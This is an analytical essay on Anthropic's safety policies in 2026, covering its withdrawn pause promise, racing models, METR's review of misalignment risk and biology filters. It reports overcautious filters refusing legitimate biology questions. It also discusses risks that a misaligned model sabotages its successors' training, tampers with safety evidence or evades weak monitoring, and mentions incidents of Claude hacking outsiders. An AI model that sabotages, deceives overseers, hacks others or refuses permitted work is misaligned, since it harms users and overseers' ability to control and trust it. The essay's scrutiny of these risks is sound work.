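Anthropic has said it wants to lead partly because leading gives it influence in Washington. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it was under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the main problem with the draft.

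On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, published nine charges against Anthropic. Several were about its pursuit of speed. He said it was building its own chip team, had signed deals for $500 billion in computing power, was spending a great deal of that power on accelerating AI research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had given up its promise to slow down or stop on its own, and that it was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which set no binding rules for models used inside the company.

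The remaining charges concerned what Anthropic had said in public and to lawmakers. Calvin cited the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law, and a comment that "you can’t do safety from second place". He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, had caused incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

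Amodei replied at length two days later. He called the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude in research ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and he defended the changes to the framework as necessary flexibility. He took responsibility for the letter, the comment and the draft bill, which he agreed Anthropic could have handled better. Then he gave his own list of nine things from the past year that he said had been "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits":

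- helping to pass SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, when AI regulation was politically unpopular
- putting strict biological safeguards on its models, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it
- withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with proposals for federal regulation
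- refusing the government's terms for military use
- supporting export controls on chips
- declining to sell to companies controlled from China
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- making a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

Amodei was open about the trade-offs. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes what he wrote about the Mythos delay: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The dispute over military use was still hurting the company in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and that an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections however the case ended.

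The list is fairly good evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Any company can easily talk about safety, but one that only wanted the reputation would have avoided a fight with its own government. Amodei conceded that one could find an ulterior motive for each decision, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of them. Even allowing for that, Anthropic seems to have made real sacrifices.

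But the same list counts against the idea that safeguards require little sacrifice. Each item supports Anthropic's sincerity only to the extent that the company gave something up. If withholding Mythos lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, it can't also be an example of a safeguard that caused little delay. Amodei can still say that Anthropic made these sacrifices and stayed at the frontier, which is the modest version of the claim.

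Not all nine are safeguards, either. Lobbying for SB 53, writing an essay, supporting export controls and donating stock don't limit what any Anthropic model does or who can use it. The biological safeguards, the Mythos delay and the refusals to deal with the Pentagon and with Chinese-controlled companies do. Of those four, the biological safeguards are the clearest case of something Anthropic's written framework required. The refusals were choices about customers, made outside the framework, and they are better evidence about the people running the company than about whether its written rules work.

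### Two models of racing

Whether a leader can make such sacrifices without losing its lead depends partly on how far ahead it is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a simple case of this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team by an equal amount. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's s. The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is measured by their enmity, e. Enmity is 0 if a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and 1 if it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

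Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore won't try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, and the leader can be as careful as

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5, and at 0.2 it allows complete safety. Safety fully survives competition in this version when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

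If no team knows any capabilities, not even its own, each chooses s = μ / (n × e), again up to 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which capabilities vary. With μ at 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. More competitors make the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. When two such teams can see each other's capabilities, the winner's safety averages about 0.33 instead of 0.5, because the average gap between their capabilities is a third.

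The model suggests that a narrow lead for Anthropic would do little for safety, because the benefit depends on the size of the lead. CA23 expects the company to have less than a month of lead to use for safety. Enmity matters just as much in the model, since distrust of competitors makes the race more dangerous even if nobody's capabilities change. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the case for racing ahead of them depends on their being less trustworthy.

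Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. It leaves out the benefit Amodei relies on, which is that precautions also attract good researchers. If they do, some precautions make a team faster overall, and every team would take at least those, however close the race. Once the next precaution would slow a team down more than the added talent would speed it up, the original model applies again.

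In work on trade-offs between safety and performance, Robert Trager and co-authors (2022) examined what happens when safety takes less effort to achieve. Developers can put the effort they save into performance, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster, so risk doesn't necessarily fall. For example, a developer might be putting 60 units of effort into performance and 40 into safety when a discovery halves the effort needed for any given level of safety. If it keeps putting 40 into safety, its model will be much better protected. If it puts 20 into safety and 80 into performance, its model will be more powerful with the same protection as before, and may well be more dangerous.

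On this account, safety survives competition when developers put enough of the savings into safety to outweigh the danger from any extra performance they pursue with the rest. This is more likely when a small performance advantage wins few extra customers, or when more powerful models aren't much harder to protect. Neither condition fits frontier AI well. So when rivals adopt a technique that Anthropic has published, as Amodei hopes they will, their models don't necessarily become safer. A rival that learns how to run a misuse filter at half the cost might filter twice as thoroughly or release a more dangerous model behind the same filter.

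## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

A company can try to resist competitive pressure by promising to stop if its safeguards fall behind its models. Anthropic made such a promise on 19 September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew it on 24 February 2026.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Its safeguards were meant to prevent both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it couldn't yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

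If Anthropic could train a model that needed ASL-3 before it could provide ASL-3, it was supposed to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic's central promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build models faster than it could meet the matching requirements. Scaling means training larger and more capable models, so the promise covered training as well as release. Covering training matters because thieves can steal a model that the company has never released.

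### The 2023 debate over whether the promise was real

The pause letter of March 2023 had asked for a stop of at least six months. That October Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in the essay "RSPs are pauses done right" that a policy like Anthropic's was better. He reasoned that people who want a pause presumably have some idea of what must change before training can resume, so they should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. A pause of fixed length might end with the safety problems unsolved, whereas Anthropic's would begin only if a model needed safeguards that the company lacked, and would last until the company had them.

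Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, took the opposite view in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". He thought these policies lacked things that other industries consider basic, such as a statement of how much risk is acceptable, and that they let companies promise a great deal while delivering little. Another critic complained to Hubinger that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, or for how long. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own. He added that Anthropic had committed to set conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached that level.

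Hubinger was right that anyone could read when Anthropic was supposed to stop, at least as far as ASL-3. But Williams and Freund note that the policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could also always revise its commitments, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He grants that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

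Many people did get that impression, some of them from Anthropic's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger saw a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 its traders put the chance at about zero.

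After Anthropic withdrew the promise, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. That is a fair reading of some of his words, but it does not answer Campos's objection, because a clear rule restrains a company only if the company expects to keep it even when that requires a large sacrifice.

### How a pause rule could speed up safety work

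Anthropic hoped the promise would act as an "internal forcing function". If a model can't launch until its safeguards are ready, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to help with the safeguards.

Suppose a new model will be ready in ten months and its safeguards, with their current staff, in fourteen. Without a pause rule, the company releases the model in month ten and finishes the safeguards in month fourteen. With the rule, the company might move some engineers from the model to the safeguards, so that both are ready in month eleven. The rule would then work as a forcing function for safety, bringing the safeguards forward by three months, but it would also delay the model by one month. This supports the strong version of the compatibility claim only if the earlier safeguards also prevent some longer delay, such as a halt after an accident.

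Anthropic reports that the forcing function worked, and that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers to meet ASL-3. But this is the company's own account of one safety level, and nobody can observe how quickly it would have built the filters without that requirement. Some rivals have built similar filters. There is less evidence about dangers from the models themselves rather than their users. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that the policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with human misuse.

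The mechanism also depends on staff believing that the rule will hold. In the example, engineers who expect their managers to relax the rule in month ten have little reason to stop working on the model. A company facing a delay can end it by finishing the safeguards or by changing the requirements they must meet.

### No public halt, and a series of changes

Anthropic never publicly halted a training run under the promise during the 29 months it was in force. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others carry on, "has not yet arisen". One explanation is that its safeguards always kept up with its models, but Anthropic also changed the rules several times as those models improved.

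Anthropic made the largest of its early revisions in October 2024. The 2023 policy had called for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there on its own. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests and faster preparation but would no longer trigger the safeguards automatically, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind weren't dangerous enough to need them. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger level, because its tests couldn't support such precise predictions.

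In the same revision, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, and argued that the shorter deadline led to rushed, worse tests. The delay was minor and the argument may well be right, but a company that tests half as often and keeps no fixed margin is more likely to find out late that it should have stopped.

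In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. Hubinger had given his critic much the same assurance in 2023. At the same time, the company added thresholds beyond ASL-3 for models that could help state weapons programmes or automate AI research, but it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards that were supposed to go with the highest ones.

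On 14 May 2025, the same month it switched on ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard. The standard had already not required protection against theft of the weights by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it did not require protection against theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a trick for getting past the filters than from theft by an employee. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, so meeting it is weaker evidence that safeguards can keep pace with models.

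The last change before Anthropic withdrew the promise concerned AI research. Under a threshold named AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The case had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it abolished the threshold, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. The company admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

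This looks like changing a rule just before breaking it, but two points count in Anthropic's favour. It had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues. And Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, so the company didn't improvise it for one model. Even so, Anthropic made the change before anyone could see what it would do after crossing the threshold.

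### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. It now lists the safeguards it plans to implement whatever its rivals do, such as keeping up its ASL-3 protections, separately from those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide list if other developers don't.

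The demanding security measures are on the second list, including protecting model weights roughly to Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously committed to this itself. The next level up, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" according to RAND, and Anthropic cites this as a reason why one company can't promise everything that safety might require.

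Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals' were weaker. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic often won't know what its rivals are doing, and in those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, where the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

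Anthropic replaced the promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If its justification relies partly on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report.

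Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
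- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The first promise resembles the racing model described earlier, in which a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If Anthropic is two months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, it promises to wait about two months. Neither promise covers the case of a careless rival close behind, even though Anthropic considers that case likely enough to prepare for.

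### The argument about rivals who do not stop

Anthropic left that case out on the grounds that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the same reason when he denied that the new policy was a U-turn. He said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The argument is strongest if the rival would be just as fast and reckless whatever Anthropic did, which often won't be the case. Suppose two companies would each prefer to pause, but each expects the other to continue. Both then continue and take a risk that neither wanted. The promise to delay when competitors are also careful is meant to help with this. But it requires strong evidence about safety work inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the condition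 holds.

Anthropic's October 2024 exception allowed it to lower its safeguards only to keep up with a less careful rival, and only if doing so would add little risk. Mowshowitz notes that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to pass a threshold before any rival does. He worries that the company could use its rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any risk.

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a long report admitting to high risk would not be. They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred that it drop the promise openly.

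They also say they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If outside experts didn't expect the company to keep the promise, withdrawing it reduced safety less than it appeared from the headlines. But in that case the promise was also weaker evidence for the compatibility claim than it seemed when Anthropic made it.

Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They added that it could have made more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, without giving up much.

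Mowshowitz agreed that a company that won't keep a promise should admit it early, but his main complaint was that people had relied on this one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the same complaint in more detail. In his view, Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. He wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable.

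Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave. Thomas conceded that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism. He rejected the charge about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that lawmakers could adopt them. Karnofsky's defence was that nobody knows enough to choose binding rules years in advance, and that Anthropic had already come to regret some of its own.

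Thomas saw some success even in the failure, since it is better to test a rule voluntarily than to discover its flaws after it has become law. That seems right, but the result is awkward for the claim that written frameworks make safety and speed compatible. After more than two years, the company that invented this kind of framework concluded that its thresholds were too vague to determine when it had to act, and that it couldn't keep to its strictest requirements while other developers raced ahead.

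### How the policy has worked since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it hasn't promised to. That may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has actually considered a pause. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

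In April and July Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research, which defines a "highly capable" model. A company now crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard because it means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so a year at double the pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

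The July wording excludes a case that may seem to count. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI researchers keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the pace of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement.

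On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and not on what it had observed in current ones. So the company narrowed the definition and then declared it met four months later, on a forecast. A company that only wanted to avoid its own thresholds would hardly have done that. But the declaration no longer obliged Anthropic to stop unless one of the two conditions about rivals also held. This fits its complaint that the old rule had discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a line. (It did announce a six-week delay to its next frontier model on 30 November, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.)

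The Roadmap has produced some results. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that an automated system for attacking the company's biological weapons filters had met a goal almost three months early. The goal was to find weaknesses at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding them. This suggests that safety work can progress without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic picks goals that it thinks it can achieve, and it met an earlier one, to launch ambitious security projects, by choosing two projects and starting work on them. Goals like these don't test whether the company would hold back a model for safety reasons.

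### METR's review of the risk from misaligned models

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, Chris Painter of METR said the company was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. That autumn METR could check his claim against the new Risk Reports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic uses its models heavily in its own research, so a misaligned model, one that acts against its makers' intentions, might sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. In the report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from very low.

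Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do serious harm without anyone noticing, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. For a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment, it says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

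METR published its assessment on 20 October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but that the risk was at that level mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

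The reason for the low risk matters, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of secret sabotage, a 10% chance that such a model would attempt it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities loses that protection as it makes them more capable, and has to replace it with better alignment or safeguards.

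On safety, the compatibility claim is that safeguards can keep the risk low while capabilities advance quickly. Anthropic's models did advance quickly, and METR agreed that the risk was low in July. But if the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous, this record is weak evidence about whether the safeguards would work on more capable ones. METR didn't find that the safeguards would fail. Its review covered misalignment, not the filters against biological weapons. People can test those filters by attacking them, but Anthropic has yet to provide comparable evidence for its safeguards against misalignment.

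The review also bears on what replaced the pause promise. Under version 3.0, outsiders would learn mainly from Risk Reports that the danger has become too high. If Anthropic's methods might miss an increase in risk, its reports might keep describing the risk as low. To its credit, the company let METR see the unflattering examples and publish its conclusions. Otherwise, outsiders would have had a more favorable impression.

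METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities as protection, and those limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the same July models. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Five days later Anthropic made its declaration to investors. It now expected AI to double the pace of AI progress, which would also leave less time to find a better reason for trusting its models than their limited abilities.

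## Safeguards against biological weapons and their cost to legitimate users

Anthropic has measured how well its filters against biological weapons withstand attack and how many requests they block. It first used such filters on a model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those protections are the clearest candidate for a safeguard that was ready in time.

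### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, fell well short of this but had shown some improvement at tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to have stronger protections ready for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them.

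Anthropic's *System card* describes tests of Opus 4 that included trials of how much the model helped with acquiring a biological weapon, long virology tasks and probing by experts. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4 protections, but not that it needed ASL-3. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections.

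Anthropic called its decision proactive and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved not to need them. But its policy gave it less choice than that suggests, because ASL-3 was mandatory for any model the company hadn't shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had to turn on the protections or keep testing, and testing takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. Having the protections ready therefore probably let it release Opus 4 sooner than the policy would otherwise have allowed.

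The main protection was an automatic filter on requests and answers. Slower, more accurate software searched past conversations for anything the filter had missed, and Anthropic planned to retrain the filter within days or weeks of learning of a weakness. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The file is so large that a thief would need a long time to copy it at that speed, which gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

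With some qualifications, Anthropic's safeguards seem to have been ready in time for Opus 4. Its announcement mentions no delay, and the company had started work well in advance. It recruited outsiders to attack an early version of the filter in 2024, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a further round against undeployed filters. However, the filters at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered three other kinds, and Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in the month of the announcement. Building the safeguards may also have taken money and engineers away from Opus 4 itself.

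### Why most blocked requests are harmless

The filter consists of classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of what it permits and what it doesn't. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes large numbers of sample requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell them apart. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer while the model is still writing it. Each scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the conversation stops if either score passes a cut-off.

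Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before its classifier blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more people with innocent questions. A better classifier can reduce both missed threats and false positives, but any given classifier has this trade-off.

When threats are rare, catching slightly more of them can mean blocking many more legitimate users. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 10 conversations in a million come from people who want to build a weapon. With a lenient cut-off, the filter catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, or about 500 conversations, so more than 98% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. With a stricter cut-off, it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000, which is 4,500 more harmless conversations blocked to catch one more dangerous one.

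Anthropic's filter might be worth having even if nearly everything it blocks is innocent, given the harm one person with a biological weapon could do. Any filter for a very rare threat will block mostly innocent requests unless it almost never makes a mistake, so a biologist who finds this pattern hasn't shown that Anthropic built the filter badly.

### What the filters cost on average

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's first measurements in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their prototype was hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. They then built a lighter version and tested it on 5,000 random conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

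These figures support the compatibility claim less than they seem to, because the lighter version screened only for chemical weapons. When the team applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader subject matter, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much as the lighter version. The people Anthropic paid to break the filter, about 183 of them active, had attacked the prototype, while the lighter version faced only automated attacks. The low refusal rate and the best evidence of strength therefore come from different systems.

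A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a filter that needs much less computation because it screens in two stages. The first stage is a very simple check on the model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. This check sends about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, and blocking depends on the two scores combined. Since the first check doesn't block anyone by itself, it can be oversensitive.

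The new system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters. If that generation added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%. (Amodei's figure of close to 5% for some models, also from January 2026, is higher, perhaps because those models used older filters.)

To measure refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and recorded what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. In their own comparison of systems, the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the improvement was much smaller than the nearly eightfold drop from the 0.38% of the year before, the figure they use for comparison. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036% of requests, fewer than the final one. The final design needed less computing than all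 of them and was harder to break. The new work mainly reduced computing and spared few additional harmless requests.

### Why the average tells a biologist little

Most Claude users don't ask about anything resembling weapons research, so the filter rarely stops them. In the example above, the lenient cut-off blocks 500 harmless conversations in a million. If 5,000 of the million are about advanced biology and all 500 blocked conversations are among them, the filter blocks one in ten of biologists' conversations, while the overall rate is still 0.05%.

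Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in chemistry. Their filter wrongly blocked 1.50% of questions in a standard exam-style test, but 26.05% in a much harder set that demands expert knowledge. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the team expected the problem to shrink as models improved. The low-compute first check in the 2026 design may offset that improvement. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

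Even better classifiers can't always distinguish legitimate researchers from people making weapons. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and someone making a weapon may need to grow it too. If both send the same request, a classifier that uses only the text will give both the same result.

### Biologists and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests showed the model could give a malicious user biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic therefore launched it with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. When the filter blocks a question, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic admitted at the launch that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

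Anthropic used such a broad filter because a precise one wasn't ready. It estimates that waiting for the precise filter would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The broad filter avoided that delay but made the model less useful to biologists, which is a different result from the one with Opus 4. Comparing only the launch date with the date on which some filter was working would not reveal this loss.

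One might argue that Anthropic's choice was right if the alternative was delay, because biologists would then have had no access to Fable 5 either.

That defence holds up, because delaying the launch would have made everyone else wait as well. The main worry is that launching reduces the pressure to finish the better filter. In this case the work continued, and in August a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%.

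Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by the time Anthropic loosened the safeguards, the over-blocking had become a running joke and some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now get through far more often, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

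The loss to those professionals may be large. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that general biologists working with Mythos matched specialists and completed an analysis in 16 hours that would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. If these results are even roughly typical, a biologist whom the filter sends to a weaker model loses substantial help with their work.

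Complaints went beyond Fable 5. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes Claude's filters as erratic. In the same week, Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. The researcher and a colleague, Joshua Quick, then asked several models about a laboratory technique used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered. Quick, an expert on the technique, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

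This test used one question and one grader, so it is weak evidence of which models are better at biology. But the refusal probably made nobody safer, since the same information was available elsewhere for a few cents. Anthropic's case for strict filters is strongest where its model can do something that no freely available model can, and it weakens as open-weight models catch up.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family on its tests of skills relevant to biological risk, because they refuse the risky tasks. The lower scores are partly an intended effect of the safeguards, but the skills tested include troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which legitimate researchers also need. Frontier models as a whole still improve on these tests, even when SecureBio counts refusals against them.

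Amodei doesn't dispute the cost of the biological safeguards, which he counted among his nine costly decisions. Constantin reports him saying that they are strict enough for biologists to joke about. If rivals can win some customers from Anthropic by offering looser filters, that competition works against the race to the top.

### Access for vetted scientists

If a filter can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker from what they write, Anthropic can try to find out who they are. It did this on a small scale with Opus 4. Organisations with which it had an established relationship could get exemptions from parts of the filter after it had checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage rules. Anthropic kept monitoring them and could switch the filter back on.

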